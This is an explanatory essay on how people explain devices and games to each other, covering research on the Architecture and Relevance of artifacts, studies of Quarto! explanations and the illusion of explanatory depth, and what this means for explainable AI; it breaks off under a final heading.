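# What everyday explanations of technology imply for explaining AI systems

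## What does it mean to explain a device, and why do designers of AI explanations study it?

People explain devices, games and software to one another every day, and researchers in psychology, linguistics and computer science record and analyse these conversations. They do so partly because many AI systems produce outputs that their users, and often their makers, cannot explain. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make such systems understandable, and some of its researchers think it should start from the explanations people already give each other.

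In a typical case, a woman explains a messaging app to her father. She tells him to type in the box at the bottom and press "Send". He asks what each message costs. She says messages are free because they travel over the internet. Then she sees him frown and asks whether his phone has internet when he leaves the house. In this research, she is called the explainer, he is the listener (the studies write "explainee"), and the app is the explanandum, or the thing explained.

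*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) contrasts everyday explanations like hers with scientific ones. A scientific explanation typically answers a why-question and aims at causal knowledge. An everyday explanation may just as well answer "what is it?" or "how does it work?" It can be simple, incomplete or even inaccurate, and the father may still manage to send his message.

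### What explainable AI usually delivers

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. The standard XAI output lists the inputs (income, debts, age of the account) with a number showing how much each pushed the decision toward approval or refusal. According to *From XAI to Stories* (2026), SHAP and LIME are the two most widely adopted methods for producing such lists.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are the inputs. The value for input $i$ is

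$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|\mathcal{F}|-|S|-1)!}{|\mathcal{F}|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output given only the inputs in $S$. In words: see how far the output moves when $i$ joins each possible group of the others, and take a weighted average. With made-up numbers, let the average applicant have a 50% chance of approval. Knowing only this applicant's income raises that to 60%, knowing only the debts lowers it to 40%, and knowing both gives 45%. Income adds 10 points if it comes in first and 5 if it comes in after the debts, so its value is 7.5. The debts take away 10 points or 15, so theirs is −12.5. Together they account for the 5 points between this applicant and the average.

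LIME fits a simple linear model to the complicated one around a single prediction, and the user reads the simple model instead. *XAI-Arena* (2026) also lists counterfactual methods among those in common use, which look for the smallest change in the inputs that would have altered the output ("with €3,000 less debt, the bank would have approved the loan"). In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight of 15 experts on language software named SHAP among the methods they had used, and seven named LIME. This is a small group from one branch of AI, but their answers fit the general picture that XAI mostly produces rankings of inputs.

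The arithmetic is sound, but that doesn't mean a rejected applicant can do anything with "debts: −12.5".

### Miller's argument

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, suspected that hardly anyone was asking what it means to explain a device. Their subtitle, about inmates running the asylum, comes from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers designing for themselves. To check whether explainable AI had the same problem, they took the 23 articles on a workshop's reading list, set one aside and judged 17 of the rest to be on topic. Four of those 17 cited relevant social science, and only one had built a model on it.

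The paper calls this a light scan and points out an awkward case. The researchers who invented LIME scored zero for use of social science, yet they had worked out for themselves how users judge explanations, through a series of experiments with people. So a zero does not prove that a method's designers ignored its audience.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller 2017, published as a journal article in 2019) developed the complaint into a full argument. Miller wrote that most XAI work relies on the researchers' own intuition of what a good explanation is, but the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps someone who does not understand it. Philosophers and psychologists have spent decades studying how people produce and judge explanations, so Miller argued that XAI should build on their results. The paper surveys more than 250 publications and draws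 out four findings that Miller believed most AI researchers did not know.

The finding with the most direct consequences for design is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened nearly always means "why P rather than Q?", and which answers are useful depends on the unspoken Q. Miller and colleagues give the example of a man who opens a window. "Because he was hot" doesn't help someone who wondered why he did not turn on the air conditioner, since being hot would explain that too. Explanations are also selective, in that people expect one or two causes and hardly ever the complete set. People find causes more satisfying than statistics, even when the statistics are correct. Explanations are social as well, because the explainer fits them to what they think the other person already believes.

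Miller claims only that human explanation is a good starting point, which seems hard to dispute. It does not follow that a machine should copy everything people do. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that people disproportionately favour simple explanations over likelier ones, and a system that catered to this preference might leave its users satisfied but mistaken. Research on people can show designers what listeners expect, but designers still have to test whether meeting those expectations helps listeners.

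Researchers seldom test AI explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 explainable AI papers, of which 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract. Only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested explanations on people. The figure is probably too low, because the search would miss any paper that ran a user study without using one of the search phrases. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five involved real users. Even by that estimate, most claims that a method makes AI understandable are made without evidence that it helped anyone understand.

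### The two sides of a device

Miller's survey leaves out explanations of devices. Miller uses "everyday explanation" to mean an account of why a particular event or decision occurred. The father with the messaging app wanted to know what the app was and what he could do with it, rather than why something had occurred. People will want to know the same things about AI systems. A group of researchers at Paderborn and Bielefeld universities in Germany has studied this kind of explanation, starting from a theory in the philosophy of technology.

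Kroes and Meijers (2002) argue in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* that a technical artifact is both a designed physical structure and the bearer of a function that depends on human intentions. Physics can describe the mass of a hammer's head, the hardness of its steel and the leverage of its handle, but not what the hammer is for or whether it does its job well. Describing it only as a thing for driving in nails leaves out why a glass hammer would be useless. A person needs both descriptions to fully know what a hammer is.

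Winkelnkemper, Höper and Schulte (2024), in *ARIadne*, adapted the theory to digital artifacts. They ask the reader to imagine that humanity has vanished and that aliens come across its machines. The aliens could measure every part and still struggle to work out what many of them were for, because the purpose was never in the parts. For the two sides they use the terms architecture and relevance:

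- **Architecture** is what an artifact consists of and how it works inside. For software this includes algorithms, data structures and protocols as well as hardware.
- **Relevance** is what the artifact is for and why it matters. It covers function, but also the goals and values that people attach to the artifact, its effects on society, and the laws and norms around it.

Relevance is meant to cover more than function. People choose one messaging app over another because they want privacy, and this pushed companies to add encryption, though nobody would say that privacy is the purpose of a messaging app. An explanation that covered only sending messages would leave this out.

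*Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) notes that a recommender system, the kind of software that suggests the next video to watch, is also a technical artifact in this sense. Its Architecture might consist of a record of what each viewer has watched, a model that uses the record to predict what the viewer will pick next, and a procedure that turns the predictions into a ranked list. Its Relevance includes helping a viewer find something among millions of videos, the money the operator makes while the viewer keeps watching, and any influence the ranking has on what people know about the world, even if no designer intended it. A SHAP-style list of the inputs behind one suggestion belongs almost entirely to the Architecture. *Adding Why to What?* (Terfloth, Schaffer and colleagues, 2023) gives the severity of an automated decision and the implications of a recommendation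 as examples of Relevance.

The line between Architecture and Relevance is blurry. Winkelnkemper and colleagues hold that nobody can explain any piece of Architecture without at least touching on Relevance. In their account, the two meet in an artifact's features, such as the ability to send a text, because a feature is both something the machinery does and something a person wants done. Keeping up a friendship is a reason to use a messenger, but it isn't a feature, since no messenger can do it. Researchers who sort the sentences of a real conversation into Architecture and Relevance therefore have to make judgement calls, and their results depend somewhat on those calls.

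### Explaining as joint work

The dual nature theory classifies what can be said about a device but leaves open who decides which parts to discuss. In *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024) favour co-construction, the view that explainer and listener shape the explanation together as they talk. They reject an older view in which the explainer decides what to cover and the listener only receives the explanation.

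In rough outline, the explainer watches the listener's words and behaviour for signs of understanding or confusion, which is called monitoring. The explainer uses these signs to keep revising a partner model, a set of beliefs about what the listener knows, wants and can follow. This model guides what the explainer does next, including how much help to give. Researchers use the word scaffolding for help that an explainer fits to the listener's current ability. The listener also shapes the explanation by asking questions, nodding, objecting or looking blank. When the father asked about the cost, he moved the conversation from a button to a network, and his frown moved it on to mobile data, which neither of them had planned to discuss. To some extent, then, the two people work out what needs explaining as they go.

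A bar chart of Shapley values does not adapt to who is reading it or how they react. For anyone who accepts co-construction, this is a basic defect that better charts cannot fix. How much listeners influence what explainers say is an empirical question, though. *Between Function and Meaning*, a summary from TRR 318, the Paderborn and Bielefeld research centre, describes explainers who took listeners' interests into account but still mostly explained how the object works.

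### Knowing that and knowing how

An explanation should leave the listener with some understanding, which can take at least two forms. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish comprehension, knowing that something is so and being able to say it, from enabledness, knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep.

The main example is a short computer program that prints the song about 99 bottles on a wall. The program repeats a few lines while a counter is above zero, and subtracts one from the counter each time. A learner with shallow comprehension can say that the lines repeat while the counter is above zero. A learner with deeper comprehension would see that the last round will wrongly print "1 bottles". A beginner with shallow enabledness might manage to make the song start at 77, while someone with deep enabledness could rearrange the program to correct the grammar.

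A person can have either comprehension or enabledness without the other. Native speakers of English use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly, but many could not state the rule. Buschmeier and colleagues doubt that people can get very far this way with complicated tasks, which usually require some comprehension to do well, and they expect comprehension and enabledness to grow together over the course of an explanation. When both are deep, a person gains what they call agency, the ability to control and adapt the digital environment. A viewer who can say that a recommender ranks videos by viewing history, but has no idea how to stop it suggesting horror films, has comprehension without enabledness, and enabledness is probably what matters to most users.

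The model has no fixed standard of depth, because what counts as deep depends on the subject and the listener's goal. Anyone who wants to measure understanding has to write a test for a particular artifact.

### Why a board game

For much of the German research, that artifact is Quarto!, a two-player game by the Swiss mathematician Blaise Müller. It has a four-by-four board and 16 pieces. Each piece is tall or short, light or dark, round or square, and solid or hollow, and each of the 16 possible combinations occurs once. A player wins by completing a row, column or diagonal of four pieces that share at least one trait (all tall, say, or all hollow) and calling "Quarto!". Players choose the piece their opponent places next, so a careless choice can let the opponent win. Late in a game, there may be no safe piece left to hand over. If the board fills up with no winner, the game is a draw.

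Terfloth and colleagues count games as technical artifacts because people invent them and because they show both sides of the dual nature. The board, pieces and rules are Architecture, while strategy and the point of a given move are Relevance. Schaffer and colleagues also list the game's goals under Architecture, even though a winning condition sounds like a purpose. Games fit the original theory only loosely. Kroes and Meijers had physical objects in mind, and they treated computer programs as a borderline category that shares some features with social creations such as codes of law. Quarto! seems to be a similar borderline case, since explainers in the 2023 study could prepare with a boxed copy or an online version of the same game. It fits better with the version of the theory for digital artifacts, which counts rules and algorithms as structure.

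The practical reasons for the choice are stronger. People explain games anyway, so the situation feels less like an exam. Participants can learn Quarto! quickly, but it has enough strategy for explanations to differ and is narrow enough for researchers to compare them. The researchers also kept the game off the table while people talked, so explainers couldn't simply point to the pieces. They had to decide which details to describe, and had both hands free for gestures that the cameras could record.

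Quarto! is also deterministic, and neither player has hidden information. Schaffer and colleagues wanted a relatively simple game before moving on to digital apps, which they expected to have more depth.

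## What do people say about a device, and in what order?

*Adding Why to What?* (Terfloth et al., 2023) reports that people explaining the board game Quarto! tend to describe the board and pieces first and strategy later. The researchers used the dual nature theory to sort what explainers said. Scholars disagreed about whether people need to understand a device's structure before its purpose, but the researchers knew of no study of which of the two people mention first when explaining something aloud.

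### Twenty conversations, coded line by line

The researchers recruited 24 pairs of people, most of them students, and kept the two members of each pair apart until the explanation began. They dropped four pairs: two because the listener already knew the game, one because of a language barrier, and one because the game was in the room by mistake.

The 20 remaining explainers were not experts. They had played about five rounds on average, and some had played none. A researcher asked them to explain the game well enough for the listener to have a chance of winning, asked the listener to take an active part, and left the room. The explanations lasted from a little over two minutes to about sixteen, and averaged seven and a half.

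Transcribers broke the talk into short lines wherever the speaker's intonation marked off a unit, which gave an average of 332 lines per conversation. Two coders then marked passages in every transcript as Architecture or Relevance. A statement that the pieces have four properties counts as Architecture. Relevance includes one explainer's remark that players have to think harder as the board fills up, because there are more rows of three to watch, and another's complaint that losing is frustrating because the loser always handed over the winning piece.

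The coders marked 605 segments as Architecture and 273 as Relevance. A segment could be one line or several, so these counts are a poor measure of how long explainers spent on each. Every explainer but one mentioned both, but the balance varied a lot, and a few talked almost entirely about Architecture.

To compare short explanations with long ones, Terfloth and colleagues stretched them all to the same length and divided them into thirds. Architecture was most dominant in the first third. Relevance peaked in the middle third and then fell somewhat, perhaps because many pairs finished with the listener repeating the explanation of the game, and listeners repeated mainly Architecture. The researchers call the opening phase "laying out the tools" because explainers introduced the board and pieces early and referred back to them for the rest of the conversation.

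The two coders, who had worked on the manual together, reached an agreement of 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would produce. Three outsiders who didn't know the theory, using the same manual on three transcripts, reached only 0.53. The paper describes all its reliability figures as good, which seems generous for that one. Only a great deal of miscoding would reverse a two-to-one majority, but the exact shares probably depend on who does the coding.

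### Why explainers started with the parts

In a video recall interview straight after each explanation, a researcher watched the recording with the explainer, paused it at selected scenes and asked what the explainer had been trying to do and what the listener had seemed to need. The researchers could analyse interviews with only ten of the 20 explainers because they took a while to get the equipment working. They picked ten scenes from the openings and ten from just after a turn to Relevance.

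The explainers gave 28 reasons for talking about Architecture in the openings, and 26 came from their own plan for the explanation. Two explainers thought they had to describe the pieces before the goal of the game would make sense. Another wanted to run through the course of play quickly before going into depth. Others wanted to give the listener a picture of the game, and one did this by comparing the board to a small chessboard. None mentioned a need to start with Relevance.

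A listener has usually said nothing at the very start, so the explainer has little to go on except a plan. This makes 26 out of 28 weak evidence that explainers ignore their listeners. In two of the openings the listener did ask for something, and the explainers still didn't give that as a reason for what they said. This is better evidence that they were following a plan, but it is only two cases.

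For the later scenes, the explainers gave 17 reasons for turning to Relevance. Nine were about what the listener needed and eight were about the explainer's own intentions. Some listeners had wanted to know how complicated the game was, or what to watch for when building a row, and one had asked about strategy. One explainer said the point was to pass on what it is like to play. In some further cases, the researchers couldn't assign the reason to either person because the shift to Relevance had come out of the exchange between them.

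These numbers come from ten people recalling their own behaviour, and people asked why they did something can give a tidier reason than they had at the time. But the shift towards listeners' needs is large, from at most two of the 28 reasons at the start to about half of the reasons later on.

The interviews also revealed reasoning that the transcripts could not show. One explainer had described the pieces and their similarities in detail, which the coders marked as Architecture. Asked about it afterwards, the explainer said that finding these similarities was what the goal of the game really meant, and that getting four in a row was secondary. So this explainer had chosen which parts to describe, and how thoroughly, with the point of the game in mind. The explainer may not have thought about Architecture first, even though it came first in the conversation.

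### A listener who wanted to know why

The same conversation contains the clearest example of a shift from Architecture to Relevance. Somewhere between a fifth and two fifths of the way through, the explainer says that players choose the piece their opponent has to place. This counts as Architecture because it is a rule about how a turn works.

The listener can't see why players would choose pieces for each other, since sooner or later somebody will have to hand over the one that wins the game. The listener understands how a turn works and now wants to know what the rule is for.

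Restating the rule would not help. Suppose three tall pieces stand in a row with an empty square at the end. The player choosing the next piece must avoid the tall ones and also check the other rows for shared traits. A player wins by leaving the opponent with nothing safe to hand over. Choosing the opponent's piece is therefore the main decision in the game, and an explainer who says so has moved to Relevance. In the interview, this explainer said the listener's question prompted the change of subject.

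The rule was the same before and after the question. Another explainer in the study introduced the rule as what made the game interesting, and the coders marked it as Relevance from the start. The two codes therefore describe how a speaker uses a fact, and the same fact can fall under either.

In one of the milder turns, a listener asked what the end of the game looks like, which is a question about Architecture. The explainer answered and added that it gets harder to keep an eye on everything as the game goes on.

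### The topics of a game explanation

Architecture and Relevance are such broad categories that counting them can't show whether people describe the board before the pieces, or when they get to the goal. In *Exploring the Semantic Dialogue Patterns of Explanations*, Fisher, Robrecht and colleagues (2023) examined 51 explanations of Quarto! more closely, again without the game in the room. They built their categories from the conversations and found 69 small topics, such as "hollow" or "chess", which they grouped into ten blocks.

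The blocks came in a recognisable order. Explainers who mentioned the game's name or type did so at the beginning. In TRR 318's *Preliminary ADEX Coding Scheme for Explanation Nodes* (2023), the type includes whether Quarto! is a board game, an online game or a game of strategy. The board and pieces came next, followed by the goal and turns, and finally tactical tips and general features such as how long a game lasts. Comparisons with other games could come up anywhere. The most common was with Connect Four, which appeared in 61% of the explanations.

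Terfloth and colleagues found this order too, and Fisher and colleagues arrived at it without sorting anything into Architecture and Relevance. The agreement is some evidence for the order, but the two groups belong to the same research centre and used the same game, nearly the same instructions and an empty table, so any distortion from the set-up would affect both.

The order was also loose. Explainers often mentioned the goal, the turns and even the tips in the first half, then explained them properly later. Below the level of blocks, Fisher and colleagues found hardly any regular sequences apart from obvious pairs such as "square" followed by "round". They suggest that listeners may have disrupted the order, or that 51 conversations were too few to show one.

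Explainers were selective, covering 49% of the 69 topics on average and never more than 67%. They preferred concrete contrasts to general categories. All of them said that pieces can be hollow or solid, but fewer than one in ten used a general term for that trait. They also kept returning to a few points. In 28 of the 51 conversations, one of the speakers mentioned more than five times that players pick pieces for their opponents, the rule that had puzzled the listener in the earlier study. The need for four pieces in a line came up just as often.

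Listeners covered about 20% of the topics, and in all but one of the conversations they were the first to raise at least one topic. One listener, for instance, asked how long a game takes. Listeners introduced 212 topics in total. Explainers took up 152 of these immediately and 19 later, and never took up the other 41. An explainer who plans to go from the board to the pieces to the goal will therefore usually have to depart from that order a few times.

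### What people say the order should be

Experiments on which order people prefer suggest the opposite. In *A Right Way to Explain?* (2022; published as a journal article in 2023), McCarthy and Keil compared information about function (what a thing is for) and mechanism (how its parts work together). Function corresponds roughly to Relevance, and mechanism to Architecture.

In the first experiment, 160 American adults chose online whether a teacher should first teach students what an item is for or how it works. The item was a machine or a part of an animal or plant. Some participants saw the content of the lesson, and others saw only a description of the two kinds of information. Participants overwhelmingly chose to teach function first. The paper's coefficient implies that about 92% of the baseline group did so, and the other groups did not differ significantly from it.

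A forced choice like this might only show that people find function more interesting. So McCarthy and Keil gave another 320 people one explanation each, covering both function and mechanism, and asked them to rate the order from 1 to 100. Explanations with function first scored about 18 points higher than those with mechanism first. This result is more convincing because these participants had no second version to compare theirs with.

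McCarthy and Keil then asked why people prefer to hear about function first. Explaining what a car engine is for requires mentioning the car, while explaining how it works requires mentioning parts such as pistons and spark plugs. People who want function first may therefore want to hear about the whole before the parts. In two further experiments with 80 people each, participants preferred to start with the whole rather than a part, and with a part rather than a part of that part. The psychologists then tested choices in which the two preferences conflicted. Participants showed no clear preference between starting with how the whole works and starting with what one of its parts is for. When the choice was between how the whole works and what a part of a part is for, most wanted to start with how the whole works.

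The preference for function is strong when people think about a whole device, but it weakens or reverses when they think about its parts. McCarthy and Keil take this as a sign that people want explanations to move from the top down. They also acknowledge that the no-preference result may have a simpler cause, since explaining how a whole device works largely consists of saying what its parts do.

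### Do the two results conflict?

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns what explainers do and the other concerns which order people approve of. Someone can believe that purpose should come first and still start with the pieces when explaining a game to a stranger. But the results are harder to reconcile than this suggests. McCarthy and Keil asked participants how a teacher should teach students, not what they themselves would like to hear, so participants were more or less in the explainer's position. If people think purpose should come first in explanations generally, it is odd that explainers of Quarto! showed no sign of this view, either in what they said or in the reasons they gave afterwards.

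Differences in the categories may be part of the answer. A psychologist would probably call the goal of a game its function, but Terfloth and colleagues count the rules as Architecture, and the condition for winning is arguably one of the rules. McCarthy and Keil might therefore count as function some of the talk that Terfloth and colleagues would count as structure. This can't be the whole answer, because in the conversations that Fisher and colleagues analysed, the main discussion of the goal still came after the board and pieces.

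The listener's prior knowledge probably matters more. McCarthy and Keil's question makes most sense for a thing whose purpose is unclear, but people already know that a board game is for competing and having fun. An explainer who says "it's a board game, a bit like Connect Four" has covered function in a few words and can move on to the pieces. On this reading, the explainers did put function first, but so briefly that it hardly shows up in a count of segments. They also gave the game's name and type early, which fits both this reading and the preference for hearing about the whole before the parts.

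Terfloth and colleagues offer a different answer in *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026). They accept that Relevance may be easier to follow and may make listeners feel they have understood, but they argue that this feeling can be superficial when the listener doesn't understand the Architecture. In their view, explainers who start with Architecture are preparing listeners to understand Relevance. They also cite a 1987 study by the psychologist Nancy Pennington, who found that programmers reading code usually work out how the program runs before they work out what real-world problem it solves.

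The interviews give this some support, since several explainers said they saw the parts as a prerequisite. Pennington's finding is weaker support than it looks, because programmers reading code can see the code and only have to infer its purpose, whereas a listener has neither the parts nor the purpose until the explainer speaks. The claim that listeners who hear about purpose first end up with a superficial understanding is an untested prediction.

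In *Strong but wrong*, McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024) first asked 60 adults about their beliefs and again found that people want function taught first. They then randomly assigned 96 others to read a lesson with function first, a lesson with mechanism first, or no lesson at all. The lessons were about a laser welder, a power steering system, a fish's swim bladder or the light organ of a lightning bug. All 96 then answered three multiple-choice questions about function and three about mechanism.

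People who read a lesson correctly answered an average of 2.8 of the three function questions and 2.2 of the three mechanism questions, compared with 1.1 of each for people who had no lesson. The order of the lesson made no significant difference to either score. If anything, people who read about mechanism first did slightly better on mechanism (p = .061), the opposite of what the popular belief would predict. McCarthy and colleagues also cite an earlier study of their own in which teaching function first didn't help.

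This is decent evidence against a large effect of order, but it can't rule out a small one. Each group had only about 32 people, and scores on the function questions were so close to the maximum that one order could hardly have produced better scores than the other. The lessons were also short texts with pictures. A listener in a ten-minute conversation has to remember much more, and might well stop following if the explainer spends the first three minutes describing parts without saying what they are for.

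Another experiment in the same paper suggests why order might matter so little. McCarthy and colleagues taught 80 people either function or mechanism, and each group scored above chance on questions about the one it hadn't been taught. People seem to fill in some of the missing half. If so, what an explainer includes could matter more than the order. *Crowd-counting technology within the Smart City context*, for example, reports that people understood crowd-counting systems better after functional explanations than after mechanistic ones. That result doesn't show which should come first when listeners get both.

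### The missing game

A simpler explanation for the early talk about pieces is that the listeners couldn't see any. When friends teach a board game at home, they normally open the box. Nobody needs to say that some pieces are tall and some are hollow when all 16 are on the table.

Terfloth and colleagues knew this, and removed the game partly because they expected its presence to reduce talk about Architecture. That is a sensible reason in a study of what people say, but it means the design encouraged the kind of talk that turned out to dominate. Some explainers said in the interviews that they were surprised that the game wasn't in the room. The researchers concede that this could have affected the openings "quite drastically". They argue that the effect on naturalness was probably minor, since most explainers didn't mention being surprised. They also argue that people usually have to explain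 technology without being able to see inside it.

That last argument works better for an algorithm than for a board game. A hollow piece is easy to point at, but nobody can point at a recommender's ranking procedure, so an explainer has to put it into words. Explainers may also well have adapted to the empty table without thinking it worth mentioning, so their silence in the interviews isn't strong evidence.

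With the game on the table, explainers might convey Architecture more with their hands and less in words. For a simpler device, a bicycle pump, *Creating visual explanations improves learning* found significantly more structural parts in drawings than in verbal explanations. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which gave drawings one point for each part and another for its label. Still, people probably convey structure by whatever means is easiest. An explainer who holds up a hollow piece and says "like this one" is explaining Architecture first, but a coder working from a transcript would find very little of it. The order that the German researchers found could therefore hold with the game present even if the two-to-one ratio did not.

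Existing recordings might help to settle this. *Variations in explainers' gesture deixis in explanations* (Lazarov and Grimminger, 2024) describes 87 explanations of another board game, Deep Sea Adventure. Explainers began without the game, brought it out whenever they liked, and then played it with the listener. In the 24 conversations it analyses, explainers talked for about seven minutes on average before bringing out the game, out of a total of 27. The paper counts pointing gestures but does not sort the content of what people said. TRR 318's *MUNDEX Annotations* (2025) makes annotations of these conversations public, without the video.

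Even a full coding of those conversations couldn't isolate the game's effect, because the game always appeared in the later part. If talk about Architecture dropped once the box was open, nobody could tell whether the game had replaced it or the explainer had finished with it. Randomly assigning some pairs to explain with the game and others without it would separate these two possibilities. In the 2023 study, the game was present by accident in one conversation, which the researchers had good reason to exclude.

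Other features of the set-up pushed in the opposite direction. Explainers had to give the listener a chance of winning, which invited them to talk about strategy, but Architecture still came out well ahead. Architecture's lead also doesn't seem to depend on the listener having no particular interests. In a later experiment that Terfloth and colleagues summarise, explainers adjusted to their listeners' interests but kept a broadly Architecture-heavy structure.

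The bigger limit is that the study used a game. Terfloth and colleagues point out that nobody can play Quarto! competently without knowing the shapes of the pieces, whereas people routinely use digital devices without knowing how they are built, and interface designers work hard to make that possible. They also doubt that anyone could start by describing all the parts of a very complicated device, since the listener would forget most of them before hearing what they were for. They leave open whether starting with Relevance would make more sense in that case.

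## What do explainers know about the device themselves?

To begin with a device's parts, an explainer has to know what they are. This was easy in the Quarto! studies, since anyone who spends ten minutes with the game sees every piece and learns every rule. Most devices are harder to learn. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reports that people who try to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may name only one or two correct components, and may connect even those incorrectly. Unlike a lock's, a bicycle's working parts are mostly in plain view, so people can evidently look at a mechanism for years without learning it.

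They also tend not to realise how little they know. According to Keil, people often notice the gaps only once they start explaining.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth in a 2002 paper, *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes a 7 as a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 as just a vague image. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, including a zipper and a can opener.

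Next, participants wrote out how four of the items worked, step by step, with each step causing the next. Rozenblit and Keil's devices for this task included a flush toilet, a piano key and a sewing machine. Participants then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock, and read an expert's explanation. During these tasks, they rated their understanding of the same items again.

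People's average rating of their own knowledge started near the middle of the scale and fell by roughly a point after they tried to explain. This drop is notable because they were rating the same knowledge both times, and all they had done in between was try to use it. A lack of schooling is unlikely to be the reason, since the participants in the first experiment were graduate students at Yale.

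Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as how to cook pasta. People who don't know the capital of Mongolia usually notice at once, because no name comes to mind. But if they think about how a toilet works, they can picture the handle going down and the water rushing out, and that picture feels like an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil argued that people overestimate their understanding most when they can see some of the parts at work. They can then work out an explanation while looking at the device, and they mistake this for knowledge they would have without it in front of them.

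This contrast affects how far to trust the Quarto! studies. In those studies, Architecture is mostly a set of pieces and rules, which is closer to a procedure than to a hidden mechanism, so the explainers were probably fairly good judges of how well they knew it. Someone explaining a recommender system or a fridge could be quite wrong about how well they know its Architecture, and the Quarto! studies can't show what an explanation looks like in that case.

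### Is it really an illusion?

The basic result has held up. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, tested whether feeling powerful makes the illusion worse. Their three preregistered studies, with 607 people in total, again found the illusion for devices. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion, which suggests that it is more than ordinary boastfulness. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that other researchers have found the illusion in children and in experts.

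It is less clear what the drop in ratings means. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) consider whether people give high ratings at first because they misread the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* shows how easily this could happen. Someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know what to press, not how short-range radio waves carry the sound. People who rate their understanding of a zipper may likewise be thinking of how well they can use one. If so, their first rating accurately described their ability to use a zipper, which is easier than explaining how it works.

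Rozenblit and Keil trained their participants on the scale to prevent this kind of confusion, though a few examples may not be enough to undo a lifetime of using "how it works" loosely. For anyone relying on an explainer, it hardly matters whether he overestimated his knowledge or misunderstood the request. If a man offers to explain how his heating system works but is thinking of the buttons on the thermostat, he will let down a listener who wants to know why the upstairs radiators stay cold.

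*Broad Effects of Shallow Understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that people also lower their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain something unrelated. If the effect is similar, discovering gaps in what they know about a device, such as a zipper, can't be the only reason people lower their ratings, as the usual account suggests. The attempt may teach them how demanding a full explanation is, or it may just lower their confidence. In either case, the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much someone is missing about a particular device. The evidence that people miss a lot comes from their explanations, which leave out components or put them in the wrong place.

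### Getting by with very little

Keil argues that laypeople manage gaps in their understanding much as scientists do, by relying on others who know more. Most cognitive scientists who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the machine turns signals into a picture, but they know who does understand it and have reasons to trust those people. Laypeople, in his account, have a coarse idea of what causes what and a decent sense of which experts to ask about the rest.

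The woman who explained the messaging app to her father probably couldn't have said how a message reaches the right phone, but she knew enough to answer his questions. An explainer can therefore be useful with very patchy knowledge of the Architecture, as long as it covers what the listener asks about.

When people rely on others for knowledge, though, they lose track of which knowledge is theirs. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. It predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as such sources become easier to use, but this is not a measured trend. The problem affects explainers in particular, because they find out in front of a listener whether they know something or only know where to look it up.

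### Two people and a sewing machine

Rozenblit and Keil's participants mostly stopped where their knowledge ran out. To learn how people get past that point, the psychologist Naomi Miyake recorded pairs of people trying to work out how a sewing machine makes a stitch (*Constructive Interaction and the Iterative Process of Understanding*, 1986). O'Malley, Draper and Riley borrowed the method to study how people use computers. Their paper, *Constructive interaction*, describes it as recording two people discussing something they don't fully understand, in the hope of getting further together. The method suits research because two people have to say aloud much of what one person would only think.

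A sewing machine is a good choice because it seems simple and then becomes baffling. The needle pushes one thread down through the cloth, and a second thread comes from a bobbin, a small spool underneath. The stitch holds because the two threads wrap around each other. But it is hard to see how they become entwined, since the needle never lets go of its thread and no one is underneath to pass the end of one thread around the other.

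In a sewing machine, the upper thread forms a small loop beneath the cloth. A hook catches this loop and pulls it all the way around the bobbin, so the whole bobbin and its thread pass through the loop. This explanation is satisfying until you ask what holds the bobbin up without blocking the loop. The bobbin sits loosely in a holder, with a gap wide enough for the thread to slip past.

Miyake described this kind of understanding as a series of levels. At each level, people identify a function and look for the mechanism that carries it out. Once they find it, they see that it consists of smaller functions, each of which needs its own mechanism. For example, the machine locks the threads together by carrying the loop around the bobbin, and at the next level people have to explain how it carries the loop. The pairs therefore alternated between feeling that they understood and realising that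 they didn't. Terfloth and colleagues summarise the result as a cycle between identifying functions and questioning mechanisms, from which deep understanding emerged.

Miyake analysed a handful of pairs in great detail, so her study shows one way understanding can develop but gives little evidence of how common it is. Still, it offers a plausible reason why the illusion of explanatory depth is so easy to fall into. People feel they have understood at every level, including the shallow ones. Someone who stops at "the needle pushes the thread through and it catches the other one" has that feeling, and has no reason to doubt it until somebody asks how the thread catches.

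If each part of a mechanism is a function when seen from one level down, someone working out a device switches many times between asking what something is for and asking how it does that. This complicates the idea that explainers could finish with the Architecture and then turn to the Relevance. The neat order in which people present a device may differ from the order in which they came to understand it.

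### Two models of one program

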